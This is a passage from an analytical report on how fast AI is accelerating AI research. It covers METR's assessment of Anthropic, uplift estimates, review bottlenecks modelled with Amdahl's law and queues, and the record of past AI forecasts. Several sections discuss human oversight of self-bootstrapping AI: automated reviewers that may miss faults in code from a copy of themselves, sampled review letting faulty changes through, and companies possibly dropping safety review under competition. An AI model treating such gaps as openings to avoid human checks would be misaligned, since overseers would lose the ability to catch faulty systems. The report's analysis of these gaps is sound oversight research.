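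The biggest doubt is that AI tends to write more lines for the same function, so a line of code may represent less output than it did in 2024. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who completed issues both with and without access to AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If the true factor is 1.83, Kwa's central guess, real output grew 4.4-fold and the uplift is 2.1. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains more than about a factor of two. Measured in lines, output per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times. Newer models aren't much wordier than those from late 2025, so the later growth must have come mostly from something other than verbosity.

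The extra code may be barely useful. When code takes little effort to produce, people write tools and tests that they would never have written by hand. The model partly allows for this, because each extra line of code adds less than the one before, but it assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done, when they may code with AI simply because they enjoy it. Nate Rush, whose objection Kwa prints, suggests that AI code could be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it could be of very low value. That would leave roughly 2.7 times as much useful code, an uplift of 1.6 and a speed-up of 1.3.

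Kwa's own central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. In April 2026, Anthropic described its overall acceleration as "well short of" a doubling. These are compatible because an uplift of 2.5 corresponds to a speed-up of less than 1.7. I find Rush's numbers about as plausible as Kwa's, and the public data aren't enough to tell which are more accurate.

### Counting finished tasks

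Task completion is a closer measure of useful work than lines of code. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. OpenAI also found that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users used up to $23,000. Because OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, these figures are a better measure of how much researchers use agents than of how much value they get from them.

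To turn a completion rate into an uplift, a forecaster also needs to know how much human time each attempt takes and how much of the job people hand over. Suppose a researcher would need three hours for a task and spends 20 minutes writing the request and checking the result. The agent succeeds 46% of the time, and otherwise the researcher does the task by hand. The average human time is

20 minutes + 0.54 × 180 minutes ≈ 117 minutes

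so these tasks go about 1.5 times as fast. If they make up half the job and AI doesn't help with the other half, the researcher's whole output rises by a factor of only 1.2.

The example probably understates the benefit, because a failed attempt often leaves something usable, and agents can run experiments the researcher would never have had time for. But it could also overstate the benefit, because researchers hand over the tasks they expect agents to manage, and the success rate on the rest of their work would be lower. OpenAI's published figures are therefore consistent with anything from a modest uplift to a large one. They are more useful for showing direction, because a completion rate that doubles in seven months means the uplift is rising quickly, whatever its level. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many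 other potential bottlenecks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach looks at how fast the models improve rather than at the researchers. METR did this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with more access than any outsider had been given before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free, mostly for analysing the data.

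METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. METR had scores for both released and unreleased models, and dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. These choices matter because a model can help with research for months before the public hears of it. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself.

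From October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had since March 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made almost two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, the estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

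The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The published data don't show which explanation is correct, so it's unclear whether 1.9 or 1.4 is closer to the truth.

Most of the METR team judged, based on all the evidence, including some it could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which are easiest to score, and METR was unsure how well it applies to other work. The best models also already get most questions right on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes recent differences harder to measure.

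Critics have questioned whether the trend changed at all. The released models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos, a larger class of model, and the same slope before and after. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the internal models rule this out, and that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But a jump could still explain part of the change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards. This also fitted quite well, with the later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If the jump was real, the lower figure is better for forecasting, because a company can't keep repeating the one-time gain from moving to a bigger model.

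Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's report, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through, it also dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. Readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust, though none of this suggests that it is wrong.

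METR also checked Anthropic's own estimate. In its public August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that was still less than twofold. In the private version, Brinsa writes, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated once AI has plausibly doubled its pace, so an uncertainty of a few percent around 1.97, which would hardly matter in a forecast, can determine whether progress meets that definition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the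 company's early warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

An acceleration is not the same as a research speed-up, which counts only AI's contribution. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra pace was 0.9, and 80% of that gives a research speed-up of

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

Lifland and colleagues arrive at the same figure.

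The 80% is a subjective judgment, and METR called it substantially uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more with AI's help. AI was not yet independently making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff reported "signs of life".

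Under a rival explanation, AI contributed much less to the acceleration. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has continued since, observes that OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI was then introducing reasoning models, which companies train with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Coding agents weren't yet good enough to have caused the change. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, so its acceleration could be the same effect a year later. This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. For it to explain the pace in October 2026 as well, the gains from reinforcement learning must have continued for a year, as they apparently did at OpenAI. METR's reasons for believing that AI had become the main cause by then are redacted.

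Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made researchers more productive but argues that METR overstates how much this contributed to the acceleration. Researchers with more ideas need more computing power to test them, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research computing in proportion. METR had ruled out training compute as the cause, but experiments use a separate share of the chips. In Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration if both increase in proportion. AI's share of the acceleration then falls from 80% to 44%, and the estimated speed-up from AI falls from 1.7x to 1.4x.

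The weak point is the assumption that Anthropic could buy or reassign chips without driving up their cost. Tadepalli concedes this, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written digest of the post. But AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of extra computing power rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, instead holds that labour has accelerated but the growth of computing power has not. Figures for Anthropic's research computing over several years would show who is right. So far, the company has published how it divides its computing power only for a single point in time.

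The two sides are also answering different questions. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI caused the whole effect in the ordinary sense. But a forecast of software-only improvement holds hardware fixed, so it should exclude any gain that required extra chips. Tadepalli's lower figure is therefore the safer input for such a forecast.

### Working back from speed-up to uplift

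METR's twofold figure and the staff's 12-fold figure may be consistent with each other. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that capability depends on both training compute and software, so if growth in training compute is unchanged, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. It has to improve three times as fast if software normally provides half of the growth, and 2.5 times as fast if it provides two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for doubt about METR's figure and AI's share of it.

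The software speed-up can be used to estimate the uplift in labour. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has an exponent of 0.5, so the uplift must be the square of the software speed-up, or between four and nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that it is now about ten, which "lines up surprisingly well" with the staff's figure of 12.

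That agreement holds only if research computing power grew no faster than before. If Tadepalli is right that it rose in proportion to the uplift, squaring is a mistake. Tripling both labour and computing power triples the speed of research, so doubling overall progress takes an uplift of only 2.5 to 3, before allowing for the loss of easy improvements. That is close to the figure Kwa got from counting code. The Slack polls aren't reliable enough to distinguish an uplift of three from one of ten, because developers' estimates were so far off in 2025.

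Cotra's first step also affects Kwa's result. According to Tadepalli, Greenblatt's formula gives only the pace of software progress. If so, a software speed-up of 1.8 would make overall progress only about 1.4 or 1.5 times as fast. That is less than METR found, but it describes an earlier period, the spring of 2026.

Mixing up these quantities causes larger errors than any of the disputes about their size. Suppose people without AI would need six years to reach a milestone. Dividing by a speed-up of 1.7 gives three and a half years, and dividing by 1.4 gives a little over four. Mistakenly dividing by the staff's figure of 12 would give six months.

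### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published its pretraining loss, a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reported the loss as log-perplexity, which is high when the model assigned a low probability to the actual next word. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company hoped that developers would use the measure to set shared safety standards, even though publishing it gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

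In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

This slope doesn't show that research sped up sevenfold. It covers less than a year and a handful of models, and it doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips or people. The timing also has a more ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied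 the backlog of improvements and used computing power it already had.

A rough calculation suggests that catching up could explain much of the acceleration. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.04 over two years at the old rate, then by about 0.12 over nine months at the new one. Averaged over the whole period, the fall is about 0.06 a year, which is between two and three times the old rate rather than seven times. The remaining acceleration is still somewhat larger than METR's central estimate for Anthropic, but it could come from more chips.

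The measure also misses much of what makes current models capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI and noted that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

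## Adding the time that people need to review the work

AI speeds up some steps of the work, but people still have to spend time reviewing the results before anyone accepts them and builds on them. As the other steps get faster, review takes up a growing share of the schedule, and a forecast that leaves it out can be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

### Amdahl's law

The formula behind Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, is

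overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. However large k is, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

Suppose a company plans ten generations of a model. Each takes 60 days to build and 15 to review, and the company starts the next generation only after the review, so the plan takes 750 days. If AI makes building ten times faster, each generation takes 6 days to build and still 15 to review. The plan then takes 210 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. A forecaster who divided the original total by ten would estimate 75 days, and one who also forgot the review time would estimate 60.

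Forgetting review hardly matters while people do the building, but the error grows with every improvement in AI:

| Building speed-up | Days with review | Days without review | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 600 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 210 | 60 | 3.5 |
| 25 | 174 | 24 | 7.25 |
| 100 | 156 | 6 | 26 |

In this example, the estimate is off by more than a factor of ten once building is more than 36 times faster. The table also suggests that, once building is 10 times faster, halving the review time would help more than making building 100 times faster, saving 75 days rather than 54.

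A separate allowance for review belongs in forecasts that divide an amount of human work by a speed-up, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did with their 19 years. A forecast that extends METR's time-horizon trend already includes the usual delays, because the trend comes from models whose developers reviewed their work. Adding an allowance there would count those delays twice.

### Why queues make it worse

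Amdahl's law treats the 15 days as fixed. But if AI produces more work for the same reviewers, each piece also waits longer for its turn, and the wait grows much faster than the workload.

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, who takes changes in the order they arrive. Changes arrive at random, independently of each other, at a steady average rate. Review times vary in the same random way (statisticians call the distribution exponential), and nobody withdraws a change because the wait is too long. If the reviewer can clear c changes a day and a arrive, the average time from submission to approval is

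1 / (c − a) days

When a reviewer can clear 10 changes a day and 5 arrive, each change takes 0.2 days on average from arrival to the end of review, and half of that is waiting. When 9 arrive, the average rises to a full day, nine tenths of it waiting. When 10 or more arrive, the backlog grows without limit. With 12 arriving, it grows by about two changes a day, so after 30 working days a new change waits about six days.

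The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. If every review took exactly a tenth of a day, the average time per change with 9 arrivals a day would be 0.55 days instead of one. Two reviewers who share a queue of 18 changes a day would need about 0.53 days per change, because one is sometimes free when the other is busy. Bursts of submissions, such as those from agents that work overnight and submit everything by morning, increase the average time. In all these cases, each reviewer can still handle at most 10 changes a day. If a team runs at 45% of its review capacity and then doubles its output with AI, the time per change will rise more than fivefold, so review can become a problem even when reviewers start out idle about half the time.

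### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months. The company measured output in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company met the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

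It is less clear how much of this AI caused. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and found a gain of about 1.5-fold. The rest of the increase came across the whole company at once in early 2026, and AI may have caused anywhere from none to all of it. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

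The company also had more developers by the end, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, and the load per reviewer doubled. Automated review made up for much of the shortfall. The share of pull requests that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Together with the growth in volume, these figures imply that the number of pull requests no person had reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

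Much of the remaining human review was cursory. The share of pull requests that reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half were approved without any comment. Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the number that drew comments still rose about 1.7-fold. That was only slightly more than the number of reviewers did, so reviewers apparently had little attention to spare. If they were already at their limit, a rule requiring comments on 39% of pull requests, as before, would have limited the growth in the company's output to about 1.7-fold.

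The delays behaved much as a queueing model would predict. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of changes that a person reviewed with comments took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all merged changes, delays shrank again in early 2026, but only because more changes skipped the slow queue. Changes written by AI took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other changes of the same size by the same author. They drew more comments but no more rounds of revision, a pattern better explained by reviewers needing longer to understand the code than by the code being worse.

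No obvious harm followed. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but claim no more than that, because these measures miss faults that take months to appear and code that becomes harder to maintain. They also regard the company as close to a best case because it has an unlimited budget for AI tools and plenty of new code.

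### From code to finished software

Review is one of several steps between writing code and delivering something that works. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced AI's effect through all these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

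Developers who had adopted everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, their pull requests by about 150%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and their releases of finished software by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with new effort, such as checking and integration. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, well below the 0.7 that sceptics of a software-only explosion borrow from manufacturing, although the inputs are different. When the elasticity σ is below 1, even unlimited output from one stage raises the output of the next by no more than a factor of

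(1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1))

where θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when it receives 1% more to work on. With a σ of 0.25 the exponent is −1/3. If θ is one half, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an infinite supply of code raises it by 26%. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first doubling.

That limit holds only if people put no more effort into the later stage than before. If they spent half their time coding, and AI frees all of that time for checking, the maximum rises from 1.26 to about 2.5. Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift also relies on people moving their freed time to the scarce work, which is realistic only if they have the skills for it.

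The 30% figure may understate what the developers achieved, because a team can put more improvements into each release. It could also overstate their achievement, since Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on four large app marketplaces since mid-2025 but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. An AI company doesn't need the public to adopt its training code, so the obstacle of public adoption hardly applies to it, but the earlier obstacles do. The closest equivalent to a release would be a change that the company accepts into its next model, and no company publishes a count of those changes.

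In the model, the same proportional gain raises final output more if it comes at a later stage, because it has fewer stages left to pass through. Better AI review could therefore shorten a schedule more than better AI coding.

### Ways around the limit

In the same model, AI output becomes useful only once a person has checked it, so the usable amount is the smaller of what the AI produces and what people have time to check. A company limited by checking time can hire more reviewers or reduce the human time each change needs, but every way of reducing that time lets some errors through.

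An invented example gives a sense of the time required. Agents submit 100 changes a day, five of which have a serious fault. A person can review ten changes a day and finds 80% of the faults in them. An automated reviewer reads all 100 and finds a third of the faults.

| Method | Reviewers needed | Faulty changes accepted per day |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads every change | 11 | 1 |
| A person reads a random tenth | 1 | 4.6 |
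| Automated review of every change | 0 | 3.3 |
| Automated review, then a person reads a random tenth | 1 | 3.1 |
| No review | 0 | 5 |

The top row needs eleven people because ten would have no spare time and their queue would keep growing. Reviewing only a sample of the work avoids the queue, since the company can choose a sample small enough for the reviewer to finish in a day.

Random sampling catches very few faults, as the table shows, but it is much better at measuring how common they are. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen changes and finds all of them sound, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are faulty, assuming the reviewer misses nothing. At 3,000 changes a month, that could still mean almost 30 faulty ones. A one-in-ten sample also has a 90% chance of missing a single disastrous change. A company can do better by reading every change to its training pipeline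 and few of those to its internal dashboards, provided it can tell beforehand where the dangerous faults will be.

The evidence for automated review is better. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they can merge. When the company ran the tool on its past code, it found that automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. The company's existing checks had missed these bugs, so the tool would have added to those checks. This is much weaker evidence that the tool could replace them, because the analysis left out the bugs that people had caught and doesn't show how many of these Claude would have missed. It also doesn't show how many false alarms the tool raises, which take up people's time too.

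AI also now writes most of the code that the AI reviewer reads, whereas Anthropic attributes the code that contained the old bugs to its engineers. A model may be worse at finding faults in code from a copy of itself, since whatever led it to make a mistake can also lead it to overlook the mistake. If the writer and the reviewer always failed on the same cases, automated review would catch nothing. Using a different company's model as the reviewer would help, although models trained on similar data probably miss some of the same faults.

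Machine-checked proof removes most of the uncertainty where it applies. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, developed with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. A person reading 400 lines an hour would need about 21 working years to read it all. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

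People still have to check the statement being proved. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a given formula, but a person must confirm that the formula means what everyone thinks it means. Undetected errors in proved work therefore come mostly from proving the wrong statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement is short and well understood. Some work in AI development is similar, such as showing that a faster version of a calculation always gives the same result as the old one. But a large part of AI research cannot yet be stated as theorems. For example, nobody knows how to write "this model is a better researcher" or "this model is safe to deploy" as a theorem.

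The last option is to accept work without review. This is often sensible for changes that are easy to reverse, and the software company in the study accepted about a third of its pull requests without human review. But a fault in a training run may stay hidden until the run is over. A 15-day review that can prevent the loss of a 90-day run saves time on average if it catches such a fault in more than one of every six runs.

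A company can also keep building during the review. In the ten-generation example with tenfold faster building, starting each generation without waiting for approval would cut the plan from 210 days to 75, though it would take up to three review teams at once. A rejection would delay either plan by 21 days, so the overlapping plan would still be faster. But by the time reviewers reject a generation, the company will have built two successors and half of a third. It will have let a faulty system design its own replacements for two weeks, and it will have to discard them and lose the computing power used to build them.

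Faults also accumulate over generations. If each review has a 5% chance of passing a serious fault, there is about a 40% chance that at least one gets through in ten generations. Halving the review time may therefore seem worth the added risk in any single generation but not be worth it over the whole series.

### Whether review already limits AI companies

*AI 2027* can seem to conflict with Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that aren't accelerated limit the overall speed-up. Its takeoff forecast has AI speeding up software research 25-fold and later 250-fold. For the 250-fold speed-up, everything that AI doesn't accelerate must take less than 0.4% of the original time. In a generation that used to take 75 days, that leaves about seven hours for all human review, approvals and waiting, even if building the system takes no time.

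Kokotajlo and Lifland's answer, that an AI with better judgment needs fewer experiments, also applies to review. If the AI makes fewer, better-chosen changes, people have less to check for the same progress, so the share of time that can't be sped up isn't constant. An AI as good as the best human researcher could presumably also review work as well as that researcher. The forecast then depends less on the mathematics than on whether a company would trust AI to approve the work on its next model with almost no human check. Some companies would if they thought a competitor was about to do the same.

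The best evidence from inside a company seems to favour *AI 2027*. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI development at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how closely METR looked at human review or what kind of limit it would have counted as a bottleneck.

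The finding also concerns a company whose pace had only about doubled, and at that pace a limit can be hard to see. If review takes 15 of the original 75 days, building has to go 2.7 times faster to double the overall pace, and review then takes up 40% of the time. That would be annoying but not obviously a barrier. To double the pace again, building must become another six times faster. Because review still takes 15 days, faster building can never raise the overall speed-up above five. METR's result therefore makes it unlikely that review caps progress near today's pace, but it is little evidence about a 25-fold speed-up.

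Anthropic expects this problem. It wrote in mid-2026 that if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". It describes the same shift in computer security, where its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities within weeks, and the hard part is now fixing them quickly enough. The warning isn't a prediction that progress will stall, because a company that knows about a bottleneck can work on it, as Anthropic has with its automated reviewer.

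A cap on the speed-up lengthens the estimated wait for the first self-bootstrapping system by less than a factor of two. Extending METR's trend gave a wait of 9 months if feedback gradually raises the pace to ten times today's, and 16 months if something such as slow review limits it to twice today's. The cap would make a much larger difference to later generations, when nearly all the remaining time could be review.

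### Safety review as a choice

A company does the reviews discussed so far because it wants code and models that work, and it will keep doing them as long as they are worth the time. Safety review is for deciding whether a system is too dangerous to use or build upon. Much of its benefit goes to people outside the company, so how long the review takes depends on what the company, its competitors and governments decide. A forecast should therefore state the assumed length of safety review as a condition, much like the assumption that nobody coordinates a slowdown.

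Suppose a rule requires 30 days of safety testing for each of the ten generations in the example, or 300 days in total. When people do the building, the rule lengthens the plan from 750 days to 1,050, an increase of 40%. With building ten times faster, it lengthens the plan from 210 days to 510, which more than doubles it. A fixed rule therefore offers more protection as AI improves, but the temptation to drop it also grows.

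Outside reviews currently take longer than that. On November 5, 2026, METR published its review of a section of Anthropic's risk report. The section covered the models as of July 15. Development continued during those 16 weeks, and Anthropic's models had improved considerably by the time outsiders could read that an early warning threshold might have been crossed in July. If each of ten generations had to wait that long for an outside review, the reviews alone would take about three years. A mandatory review would probably be quicker, because the 16 weeks included preparing the report and deciding what to redact, and METR was also carrying out its larger assessment of Anthropic.

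Faster AI progress could lead to stricter review. Cotra reports that Anthropic, in its filing for a stock-market listing, said it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. If crossing such a threshold triggers longer checks, they will offset some of the acceleration. That depends on whether the company keeps to its policy when a rival is close behind. A forecaster who expects a safety review should therefore give one date with the review and one without, and say how likely the requirement is to stay in force.

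## How earlier forecasts of AI development have turned out

People have been forecasting AI since the first computers, so some forecasts can now be checked. A few were off by much more than an ordinary software schedule, and others were too vague for their error to be measured. *AI 2027* provides the most useful recent record. It contained checkable numbers that were later graded, and its dates were changed repeatedly over the nineteen months after publication.

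### Four older cases

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, estimated how much work it would take to program a computer to pass for a person in a written conversation. Turing thought the program would need about a billion binary digits and could write about a thousand a day. Sixty people could therefore finish it in fifty years, if they never had to throw anything away:

60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 billion digits

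Nobody tried the approach behind Turing's estimate of 3,000 person-years, so we can't calculate how far off it was. Turing preferred a shortcut, which KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game* describes as programming an infant mind and educating it with rewards and punishments. That is much closer to how companies train AI today.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer would fool the average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine side by side, and the questioners took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The wait was therefore at most 75 years, no more than 1.5 times what Turing predicted. His estimate of the storage needed was much further off. Another model that passed, Meta's Llama 3.1, has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each is about 6,500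 times Turing's figure. A smaller model might have passed too, but Turing's date was clearly more accurate than the reasoning behind it.

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which gave the field its name, proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer working on machines that could use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. It promised only "a significant advance" in one or more of these areas, although people often cite it as a prediction that AI would take one summer. That promise is too vague for an error factor. If the group had meant to finish the work on self-improvement in those two months, the error factor would already be above 400, because the work is still unfinished after seventy years.

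Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, was an attempt to write down common sense by hand as rules that a computer can reason with. In 1986 Lenat estimated that this would take about 350 person-years. By 2017 the project had taken well over 1,000 person-years and was still unfinished. The plan was to write rules by hand until Cyc had enough of them to understand ordinary text and learn the rest by reading. Lenat and a colleague, Ramanathan Guha, hoped this switch would happen by the mid-1990s, but reading never took over from hand-coding. Today's language models do learn from text, but without the hand-written rules. Of the four cases, Cyc is the closest to a self-bootstrapping system, because its schedule depended on the system taking over its own development.

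Many forecasts for driverless cars were too early. In October 2016, Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but the trip hadn't happened by then. In September 2012, Sergey Brin of Google said ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Google's car project, by then called Waymo, opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area eight years later, in October 2020. By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. It had just paused driverless freeway trips for the second time that year. Brin's forecast was off by a factor of 1.6 if a service in one area counts, and by a factor of almost 3 if the milestone is today's scale. If the milestone is a car that can drive anywhere a person can,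 it hasn't been reached and the error is still growing.

| Forecast | Estimate | Outcome | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: passing for human | 50 years | at most 75 years | at most 1.5 |
| Turing: programming labour | 3,000 person-years | nobody tried | none |
| Dartmouth: a "significant advance" | 2 months | too vague to judge | none |
| Cyc: labour | 350 person-years | over 1,000, unfinished | about 3 or more |
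| Cyc: learning by reading | about 5 years | not as planned after 36 | at least 7 |
| Brin: driverless cars for the public | 5 years | 8 years, in one area | 1.6 |

These cases became famous partly because they went wrong, so they can't serve as a reference class. The largest measurable error was in the forecast for a step that required an idea nobody had at the time. Forecasters have reason to worry if a schedule for AI systems that build their own successors includes such a step.

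### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded it

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI companies automate coding around the start of 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. For the period before that, it gives figures for benchmarks, revenue, computing power and other quantities that outsiders can at least estimate.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions with what happened and expressed each result as a pace. A pace of 100% means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted, and 50% means half as fast. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The highest company valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified,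 a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at roughly 65%.

To convert a pace into a date, they stretch the scenario's timetable. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication, and

21 months ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months

which moves the automation of coding to December 2027. The same stretching moves superintelligence from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. Because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, they then shifted the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

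The 65% depends on several choices that could reasonably have been different. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. They preferred the lower figure because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That is a good reason, but the choice moves the forecast for coding by up to seven months.

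The result for time horizons also depends on which prediction is used. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a typical run of the model that was supposed to produce the graph's curve, progress ran at 1.04 times the predicted pace. The first figure is better for judging the published forecast, and the second for judging the model.

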